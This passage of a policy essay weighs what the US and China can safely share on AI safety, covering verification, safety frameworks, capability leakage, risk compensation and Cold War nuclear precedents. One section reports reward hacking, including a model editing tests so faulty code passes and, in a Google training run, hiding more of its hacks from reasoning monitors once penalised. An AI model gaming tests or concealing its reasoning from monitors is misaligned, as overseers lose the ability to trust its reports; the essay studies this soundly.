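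| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Yes, because most of it serves any AI research | Sometimes | Yes, through misuse or backdoors |
| Evaluation: methods for testing models | Indirectly | Yes, on subjects such as hacking | Yes, if joint tests give it access to models |

The group concluded that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, though it didn't advise states to avoid the other two.

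Verification is relatively safe to share with a rival because it only has to confirm a claim. An inspector who checks a company's declared computing power learns whether the figure is true and, ideally, nothing else. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew beforehand how much the others would see. AI checks are harder to limit, because an inspector in a data centre may see how it is secured. A rival that helps to design the checking equipment could also leave itself a way to cheat. The group suggests developing the equipment in public and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

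Evaluation methods are riskier to share because the techniques testers need to draw out a model's full ability can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products.

RAND prefers sharing procedures to sharing technical work. In a January 2025 commentary, it suggests discussing risk management, incident reporting, the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous, and the experience of running a government safety institute. Bucknall's group would agree with most of that list but would add verification, which is technical work and may require one side to explain its chips to the other. Verification is probably worth more risk than RAND's advice allows, because a developer that will pause only if its rivals pause needs a way to check on them. The case for sharing verification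 work is strongest for methods that engineers from both sides can examine in public and weakest for equipment inside a chip.

RAND thought Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, and China has since published more on the subject. In September 2025 TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, issued guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. *AI Safety in China #23*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, notes that the guidelines don't explicitly address risks from frontier models. An American company could still borrow from them without asking permission, because TC260 published them.

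Both assessments consider what a country might lose by sharing, but not whether anyone in the receiving country would work differently as a result. The safest things to share may change engineers' work the least. For example, two states can agree on a definition of an "AI incident" without any engineer in either country doing anything new.

### Advice that fits in a sentence

Google published a warning in October 2026 against penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, and a rival could follow it the same day.

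Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. During training, a model earns a reward for good results, but it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. When the reasoning openly mentions such a shortcut, punishing the model for it looks like an obvious fix.

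Google did this by accident in one small training run that was not part of any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why the company avoids it. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks.

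A developer in Hangzhou can use this advice without learning anything secret about Google's models. It doesn't have to trust Google either, because it can repeat the experiment. It also has a selfish reason to follow the advice, since a model that secretly cheats in training is likely to be worse at its job.

A developer can break even a rule this short by accident, as Google did, so someone has to check what each grading program can see. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a rival has made this check. OpenAI, for example, has hidden its models' raw reasoning from customers since 2024, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

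The advice may also lose value as models change. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Cheng quoted the passage from Google's report and pointed out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for it didn't exist yet. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence. A developer that builds models this way could follow all of Google's advice and still have less written reasoning to check.

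Chinese developers can also give short advice to American ones. Moonshot, for example, could describe in one sentence its decision to remove hacking-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This advice would be most useful to American companies that, like Moonshot, release open weights.

### Safety frameworks in China

A safety framework is a document that states which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what the developer will do if a model has them. Anyone can copy one, and governments have spent several years encouraging companies to write them.

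At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea had organised. The UK government announced that the signatories included Zhipu, the only Chinese company in the first group. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the aim was for companies to identify red lines for worrying abilities in advance and plan what to do if a model crossed them. Each company promised to publish a framework and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its own limits. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that these included several Chinese companies, among them MiniMax.

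In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also signed safety commitments released by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Their promises included setting up safety teams and testing their models by attacking them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments in 2025, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had done what they promised there. Zhipu still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026, more than two years after it signed in Seoul. Companies outside China also had a patchy record.

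The most detailed Chinese framework came from outside the big companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that sets yellow and red lines for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen safeguards and control the release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) reports the laboratory's tests of Chinese and American models against these thresholds. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

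The researchers therefore used the framework as outside testers, who could publish a result about another organisation's model but had no power to delay its launch. National standards might eventually give the framework more force. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, and *AI Safety in China #26* reports that its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260 had already given more attention to open-source models and catastrophic risks in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that China would need a much better system for evaluating models to achieve frontier safety without heavy regulation.

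### What Chinese companies did with their own models

A company that follows a safety framework will sometimes delay or weaken a product to comply with it, and such a decision is better evidence that the company follows the framework than its signature is. Chinese companies made a few such decisions in 2026.

Zhipu's record is the most confusing. In July its founder, Tang Jie, argued that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). A month later Zhipu delayed the open release of GLM-5.3, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay this way before. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model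 to reject malicious tasks.

Anthropic's researchers nevertheless concluded that autumn that GLM-5.3 had no meaningful safeguards against misuse. The two accounts may both be true, because the downloaded weights come without screening or monitoring, and further training can remove the refusals trained into them. The delay still gave defenders some time to repair software. It also resembled Anthropic's staged release of Claude Mythos Preview that spring, but this doesn't prove that Zhipu learned the practice from Anthropic, since a company with a dangerous model and a watchful government could have thought of waiting independently.

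MiniMax went further in early December. Its tests showed that its new model, M4, could break published encryption schemes that had no known attacks, find serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and attack the company's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax strengthened its systems as a result and restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version. It planned to offer those abilities only to approved research institutions in China. This is fairly good evidence that a company that signed the Seoul commitments now acts on a dangerous test result, although the account comes from MiniMax through a state-owned newspaper.

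DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk at about the same time, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Five months earlier, it had received an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index. The policy would probably raise that grade, but DeepSeek has not yet shown that it would withhold a finished model because of it. There are some signs that Chinese developers are doing safety work beyond publishing policies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance in October, along with DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking.

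### Know-how that stays inside the company

A developer can describe a classifier, the program that screens requests, in a paragraph, but running one well takes much more knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of blocked requests are harmless. Engineers then have to work out which topics to screen less strictly and which of the angry customers are attackers testing the limits.

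Engineers learn how to work on a safety classifier from their own customers' requests and from colleagues who remember the last mistake. A rival's engineers would have to sit beside them to learn it quickly, as with the tacit knowledge behind the more advanced nuclear locks. But while doing so, the rival's engineers would also see private data and the classifier's exact weaknesses, which would help anyone trying to get past it.

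Protecting a model from theft has the same difficulty. A company can't tell a rival exactly how it guards its weights, because the rival might try to steal them. Bucknall's group thinks that rivals could still agree on general standards, as countries have done for encryption, while each keeps its own arrangements secret. They would then share the standards but not the skill of applying them.

Allies can cooperate more closely than rivals. For example, American and British government testers jointly examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, which required early access to the model and enough trust to discuss its weaknesses.

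RAND recommends building relationships with Chinese experts early, before anyone needs to share something difficult, and argues that the lack of an official Chinese safety institute did not prevent this because several other bodies did similar work. In February 2025 many of those bodies came together in the China AI Safety and Development Association. *AI Safety in China #19* lists Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government think tank among its founding members. They are good partners for writing a standard or designing a test, but the people who know why a particular classifier failed work for the companies.

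### Safety research that makes models more capable

Capability leakage is the transfer of knowledge that makes a rival's systems more powerful as well as safer. The best-known safety technique with this effect is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

RLHF began partly as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Their method starts with people comparing two pieces of a system's behaviour and choosing the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

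P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points higher than B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the main model to produce high-scoring answers, and the reward model can grade far more answers than people have time to read.

RLHF proved very useful commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year the company used the technique to make ChatGPT. The technique doesn't specify any values, so the results depend on who rates the answers. RAND points out that a developer can use it to teach a model respect for freedom or loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party.

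Sharing a safety test can also help a rival make its models more capable. If a test of hacking skill is scored automatically, a developer can train a model on its tasks by rewarding the model for solving them. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a less obvious case because its main purpose is to help people judge whether a model is safe. But RAND notes that discoveries in the field have occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which help developers with fewer chips. In 2022, for instance, researchers at Stanford tested a new design on a pattern-copying skill that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had found in existing models.

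The usual reply is that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of these techniques themselves, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts part of this but thinks a delay of a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The gap in late 2026 was small enough to support RAND's point, since a technique that saved Moonshot a month would have removed about a third of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag behind Claude. But RAND's argument applies only to techniques that are still secret. OpenAI and DeepMind published RLHF in 2017, so an American who explains it to a Chinese engineer today reveals no secret.

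Capability leakage also helps to explain which practices spread. Developers everywhere, including those with little interest in safety, adopted RLHF because it improved their products. Safety frameworks don't improve a product, and Zhipu went more than two years without publishing the one it had promised. A practice that is safe to share may therefore be one that a rival has no reason to use. The most promising practices give a rival a reason to use them, because they protect it from its own model, and they don't teach the model new skills. Google's advice about written reasoning is one example. Another is searching for ways a model could attack its developer's own servers, which MiniMax had every reason to take seriously.

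### The copying accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and says they allegedly sent millions of requests to American models.

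China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies.

The accusation is about taking a competitor's answers without permission. The ministry is right that distillation is common, since developers often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, but that doesn't answer the accusation. A Chinese company that collected Anthropic's or OpenAI's answers on a large scale would probably also have had to get around their refusal to serve China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic separately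 blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against Claude. It also identifies a large gap in the American case, which is that none of the disclosures measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to copying. Even if all six companies did what they are accused of, copying might explain only a little of their progress.

Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) noted that the dispute could complicate relations just before a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders. The leaders met anyway, but the accusation also creates a practical problem for safety testing that a summit can't solve. Testing a model's behavior and copying the model both involve sending it many requests and keeping the answers. An American company that gives Chinese testers generous access therefore can't be sure what will happen to the answers. If it limits the number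 of requests or hides the model's reasoning to prevent copying, the tests become less informative.

Distillation may spread some safety by accident, because a model trained to imitate Claude's answers may also imitate its refusals. But the company doing the copying doesn't get the tests and monitoring behind those refusals, so its engineers may not know when the refusals will fail. Its engineers also have a reason to keep quiet about where the training data came from, which is one of the first things an outside safety evaluator would ask.

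## When help makes a rival take more risk

A safeguard makes each risky act less dangerous, so a rival that adopts one may take risks more often or try things that seemed too risky before. Economists call this risk compensation. It is an objection to helping a rival even when the help works as intended and reveals no secrets, because the rival could still become more dangerous.

### Seat belts and pedestrians

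The classic study is about cars. In the mid to late 1960s the American government required several safety features in cars, including seat belts for every occupant, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. According to *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, an article on the economics website Econlib, he found that the rules hadn't reduced road deaths. In his account, extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

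Other researchers disagreed with Peltzman. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies in which seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Peltzman had instead relied on national trends in road deaths, which also depend on the economy and many other factors. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also analysed trends over time and found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it.

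Peltzman's distinction between people inside and outside the car is useful even if he was wrong about the total effect. A driver who gives up some of a seat belt's protection to drive faster at least arrives sooner, while a pedestrian gets only the extra danger. People in a rival country are in the pedestrian's position.

Suppose that each time a rival deploys a certain kind of AI system, there is a 2% chance of a disaster, and that it does this 10 times a year. A safeguard from abroad halves the hazard to 1%. The rival is reassured and deploys 25 times. (These numbers are invented.) If h is the hazard per deployment and n the number of deployments, the chance of at least one disaster is:

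P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

The risk rises from 18.3% before the help to 22.2% after it. The safeguard's benefit disappears when 0.99ⁿ equals 0.98¹⁰, at about 20.1 deployments a year. It therefore still lowers the risk slightly at 20 deployments a year but raises it at 21.

When the hazards are small, doubling the activity roughly cancels a safeguard that halves the hazard. Cancelling a safeguard that cuts the hazard to a tenth takes about ten times the activity, and few developers can expand that much. These figures are based on every deployment being equally dangerous. If the rival adds deployments it had put off because they looked most dangerous, a smaller increase in activity is enough to cancel the safeguard's benefit.

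### Locks and missile alerts

In the 1960s, some American officials feared that Soviet leaders who trusted their nuclear locks would put missiles on full alert more readily. A missile on full alert can launch within minutes, which leaves little time to catch a mistake. In the early 1960s, Soviet crews generally stored warheads apart from their missiles. This slowed any launch but gave some protection against accidents and rogue officers. Better locks would have weakened one reason for keeping the two apart.

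Peter Feaver argued that rivals are safer keeping their weapons disassembled. A thief would then have to break into two buildings to get a working bomb, and an officer acting alone would have no complete weapon to launch. Locks protect assembled weapons, so a government that acquires good locks may decide it is safe to assemble its weapons.

America's own use of the locks lends this some support. The United States could have dealt with the lone sentry guarding armed planes on an allied runway by taking the weapons back into American storage. It fitted locks instead, and its nuclear stockpile in Europe kept growing through the 1960s. The stockpile grew mainly because NATO wanted to offset Soviet tanks and troops, but the locks also answered one of the better arguments for pulling the weapons back.

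In *More Will Be Worse*, Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, thought the United States might share technology with new nuclear states if it improved safety and security without making their forces more ready for use. He warned that a broad policy of making their weapons safer could be "highly counterproductive". By this test, a better fence around a storage site is good help and a coded lock is more doubtful, because the fence protects weapons only while they stay in storage.

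Refusing help can also be dangerous. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, noted that denying countries critical materials makes those who defy the ban more likely to build unsafe arsenals. In their models, whether to help depends partly on how far the country has progressed, from before it has a weapon to full deployment. This makes sense if the main concern is risk compensation, because help can't lead a country to deploy weapons it has already deployed.

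Help may also look like approval of the weapons themselves, a concern Feaver (1992) raised about new nuclear states in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*. If a country builds a bomb against American wishes and then receives American help to keep it safe, its neighbours may conclude that defiance is rewarded. This was never a strong argument against helping the Soviet Union, which had tested its first bomb in 1949 and didn't need American approval. It is also fairly weak for AI at the moment, because no treaty forbids frontier models and the American companies that might offer help are building them too. The argument would matter more if states agreed to ban some kind of system, because helping a rival make a banned project safer would undermine the ban.

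### The safety-performance trade-off

In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled risk compensation among competing AI developers. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, introduces the model with a puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems behave as intended and tell every company and government about it, yet some years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

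Each developer in the model chooses how capable a system to build and how much risk to accept. For a given state of knowledge, a more capable system is more dangerous. A safety breakthrough lets a developer have the same performance at lower risk, or more performance at the same risk. Competition pushes the developer towards more performance. In a related model, from *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so that chance falls whenever a rival improves and it doesn't.

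The outcome depends on how much performance the developers have been giving up for safety. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the web version with Trager, explains that developers who care little about safety may already be at a "performance boundary", where further performance is too expensive to be worth having. A safety breakthrough reduces their risk because they don't use it to gain performance. Developers who have been holding back can use the breakthrough to increase performance, and a small one may then not reduce risk at all. In this model, safety help therefore reduces risk most when it goes to the more reckless developer.

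A simpler model with only one developer makes the mechanism easier to see. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell supposes that outsiders do an amount S of safety work and a developer then chooses how much capability, C, to deploy. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer gets C + k if it avoids one and zero if it doesn't, where k is how much better it considers life without the system than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises:

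e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k, or not to deploy if S is below k. The table gives the resulting chance of catastrophe when k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3, which represents the performance boundary.

| Safety work (S) | Risk with no limit on capability | Risk with capability limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 52.8% |
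| 10 | 59.3% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 62.0% | 9.5% |

With too little safety work, the developer doesn't dare deploy anything. Some safety work makes deployment worthwhile, and the risk jumps. If capability has no limit, more safety work keeps raising the risk, though more and more slowly. If there is a limit, further safety work lowers the risk once the developer has reached it. Trammell thinks aviation followed this second path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and fewer planes would crash. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work made each flight much safer.

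Modeling Cooperation calls a rise in total risk an edge case in the competitive model. It requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins, and the group thinks it highly unlikely in practice. Trammell takes the possibility more seriously, but his formula also assumes that safety improvements work at every level of performance, since doubling S always lets the developer double C at no extra risk. Real safeguards rarely work across such a wide range. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons won't contain a much more capable agent that is trying to escape its test environment.

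The same pattern appears in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states choose whether to deploy a technology or wait. In one example, with fairly low hostility and one state ahead, the result depends on the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys the most powerful version it can. Neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts if that chance is above about 20%, but both deploy their most powerful version at every stage if it is below about 17%. An improvement that lowers the chance to just under 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety insight until it can cut the risk substantially, or should work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it.

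They also find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when hostility is high, because very hostile states are already taking the gamble. If that is right, a government has the least reason to fear risk compensation when it helps its most hostile rival, though voters would like helping that rival least.

A rival may also respond to help by doing less safety work of its own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) suggests how this could happen, using a model of regulation in which one company builds a general-purpose AI and specialists adapt it for particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, while suitable rules for both improve it. The effect of help with money or computing power is also hard to predict. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds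 that cheaper computing power can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether extra spending improves safety or performance more.

### Whether AI developers are holding back

Probably the best reply to this came from a commenter on Trammell's essay, who argued that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint" and that developers already going as fast as they can have none to relax. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected that to change as systems became more dangerous.

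By late 2026 this had changed, at least somewhat. Zhipu had delayed the open release of GLM-5.3, and MiniMax had kept some of M4's abilities out of the public version, both on safety grounds. But safeguards had also helped a release go ahead. By Leicht's account, Anthropic's classifiers helped win official acceptance for Claude Fable 5, and without them the company would presumably have released the model later or to fewer people. The classifiers may still have done more good than harm, but their effect on risk has to include the risk from the release they helped bring about.

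People may also race regardless of the danger. In the simulated race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players made about as many unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. The opponent's last move mattered more. When a player was level with the opponent and had last played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe.

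This suggests that a modest safeguard wouldn't much change how fast rivals go, so its benefit would survive. The evidence is limited because the finding about opponents came from an unplanned analysis. Players also seemed more willing to make unsafe moves when the maximum risk was only 10%, although the difference wasn't statistically clear after the first round. A very effective safeguard might still change behaviour.

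Trammell notes, however, that the evidence for large risk compensation is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. An ordinary driver gains only a few minutes by speeding, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. Frontier AI looks more like NASCAR than commuting in this respect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster. They can race forever if the danger is low but not if it is high. A safeguard that made racing look survivable could therefore remove the firms' reason to slow down together.

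All these models assume that somebody in the company weighs safety against performance and acts on the answer. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, argues that this assumption fits a reasonable developer in a hurry, but fits poorly where politics decides which safeguards a company will accept. If a launch date depends on a competitor's announcement, a new safeguard may not change the date.

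The effect of help also depends on the type of safeguard. A test that finds a failure can slow a developer down, because it shows that the system is more dangerous than people thought. Tests of this kind led MiniMax to restrict M4. For this reason, Trammell lists evaluations among the kinds of work least likely to cause risk compensation. Monitoring also reveals failures, but a manager who trusts the monitor may let agents run overnight with nobody watching. A country that wants to help a rival without encouraging it to take more risk could start with tests that are likely to find failures.

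### What researchers would have to measure

To settle the matter for AI, researchers would need to know how much a safeguard reduces the risk of each deployment and how many extra deployments it causes. The second number is harder to estimate because it depends on what the developer would have done without the safeguard. Developers release more models every year anyway, so a rise in deployments after a new safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard caused it.

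Economists argued for years about the effect of car safety rules, even though they had tens of thousands of deaths a year to count. Serious AI accidents are too rare to study this way. Researchers would have to track companies' behaviour instead, such as how long a company waits between finishing a model and releasing it, which permissions it gives its agents, and how many hours those agents work without a person checking. They could compare companies that adopted the same safeguard at different times. Trammell points out that people take time to notice that something has become safer and to change their habits. A study that stopped after three months might therefore record the safeguard's benefit but miss any increase in risk-taking.

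Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for AI. Trammell asked readers to tell him of any estimate for dangers on this scale, and none of the commenters offered one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues more broadly that competition's effects on testing, safety margins and release dates still need to be established in each setting. The best evidence would be records of launch decisions, which could show whether managers approved a riskier release because a new safeguard was in place. Companies keep those records private, but an American regulator or an embedded evaluator could at least ask to see an American company's records before anyone tried to estimate the effect on a Chinese company.

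## Whether private talks between rival experts change anything

Governments and companies rarely show a rival their records, but they often let their experts meet. In a Track II dialogue, people outside government discuss a problem that their opposing governments can't or won't discuss officially. Diplomats call it Track 1.5 when serving officials join unofficially. In a backchannel, intermediaries privately carry messages between leaders.

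Private talks between rival experts make people safer only if four things happen. The experts have to meet, and an idea, a fact or some trust has to pass between them. Someone then has to take it to a person with the authority to act, and that person has to change what engineers, soldiers or inspectors do. The later steps are hard to trace, partly because governments want them to be. In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the American think tank Brookings, R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in talks with Chinese experts, says that governments have "total deniability" about the results. This means officials can deny a dialogue's influence even when it goes well.

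### Pugwash and missile defences

The Pugwash conferences, where Americans discussed weapon locks with Soviet scientists in 1963, began in 1957 with 22 participants in a Nova Scotia village. Their best-known claim to influence concerns missile defences. In the mid-1960s, American participants argued that building such defences would push a rival into building more missiles to get through them. The Soviet scientists were sceptical at first, and so was their government. At a summit in June 1967, Robert McNamara made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who wouldn't accept that a weapon meant to save lives was the problem. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each of them to two defended sites.

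Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists' private contacts helped change Soviet minds on this and other questions. His explanation depends on the third step. Few people could reach the Soviet leadership, but an idea that got there could become policy quickly because nobody below could block it. In Washington, by contrast, almost anyone could get a hearing or obstruct the result.

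Other scholars give the credit to money and power. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, for example, argued that economic decline explains most of the Soviet retreat at the end of the Cold War, and that leaders took up new ideas when they could no longer afford the old ones. A similar explanation fits the missile treaty. Moscow's defences worked poorly, and by 1969 the Americans were starting to build better ones, so Soviet leaders had good reason to trade the whole technology away. Hard bargaining would have produced much the same treaty as persuasion, at about the same time. But economic pressure doesn't explain why a government comes to accept a particular foreign argument about which weapons are dangerous, so the scientists probably mattered somewhat, though nobody can say how much.

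In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic stations, which they called black boxes, to detect underground nuclear tests. The idea reached Nikita Khrushchev within about three months, and in December he wrote to President Kennedy offering three such stations and two or three inspections a year. But the Americans wanted at least eight inspections, and the test-ban treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests, so the scientists' proposal had no practical effect.

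### The Bolshakov channel

The most direct private contact of the period was used to pass on a lie. Georgi Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington as a journalist. From May 1961 he met Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, dozens of times. His messages went directly to the top of government, while Pugwash scientists had to hope that someone would pass on their ideas.

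In the autumn of 1962, Bolshakov passed on Khrushchev's assurance that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. Khrushchev was secretly sending nuclear missiles, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. Bolshakov apparently knew nothing about the missiles, so Robert Kennedy could not have learned whether Khrushchev was sincere by judging whether Bolshakov was.

Private contact also helped to end the crisis. On 27 October Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would withdraw its missiles from Turkey if the Soviet missiles left Cuba. This promise held, and unlike with the earlier assurance, each side could check on the other. American planes photographed the missiles leaving Cuba, and Moscow could find out whether the missiles in Turkey had gone.

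AI researchers could make Bolshakov's mistake. Someone at a frontier developer might tell a foreign colleague in good faith that the company isn't training a dangerous model, and be wrong. In early July 2026, OpenAI's security leaders didn't know how much the company's agents were communicating, so a researcher on another team could hardly have vouched for the agents.

### Measuring each other's bombs

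Private scientists did better when they brought instruments. In 1974 the two superpowers had agreed not to test any bomb above 150 kilotons underground, but the United States put off ratifying the treaty because it suspected Soviet cheating. The evidence came from distant seismometers. The magnitude m of the shock depends on the explosive yield Y roughly as follows:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The value of *a* depends on the rock. The old, hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries the shock better than the rock in Nevada, where the Americans had done most of their calibration. If *b* is 0.75 and an analyst's figure for *a* is 0.35 too low, which is close to the real discrepancy, a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 440. The Americans could therefore have been accusing the Soviet Union of cheating because of this difference in rock.

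In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the Kazakh site. The main Soviet organiser was Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Velikhov was at the meeting and could take the idea to Gorbachev himself.

The governments followed with a Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Each team lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and each team calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without relying on distant seismometers. In 1990 the two countries brought the old treaty into force, with new rules that allowed such measurements. This case included all four steps, though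 officials took over for the last one.

The experiment also introduced the two countries' bomb designers to each other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and from 1994 their staff worked together on guarding Russian nuclear material. The American government's audit office reported that by February 2001 the United States had helped install complete or partial security systems for 192 of the 603 tonnes it considered at risk of theft. That is a large practical result for work that grew out of personal contacts. At one site, though, the auditors found the gate to the central store open and unattended.

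### What the exchanges with China changed

A conversation in October 1981 contributed to China's system for tracking nuclear material. Louis Rosen, who ran a physics facility at Los Alamos, was touring China when Vice Premier Fang Yi asked him how the country could catch up in science. According to Hecker, Rosen advised sending hundreds of young scientists abroad for at least a year each to absorb the environment in which good science is done. Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some.

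One of the early visitors was Sun Zuxun, who later became president of the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy. By 1994 he and other Chinese scientists who had spent long periods at American laboratories had set up the country's nuclear accounting, beginning with its two power plants. As in Velikhov's case, the person who had learned the practice came to run the institute that applied it, so nobody had to persuade a distant official.

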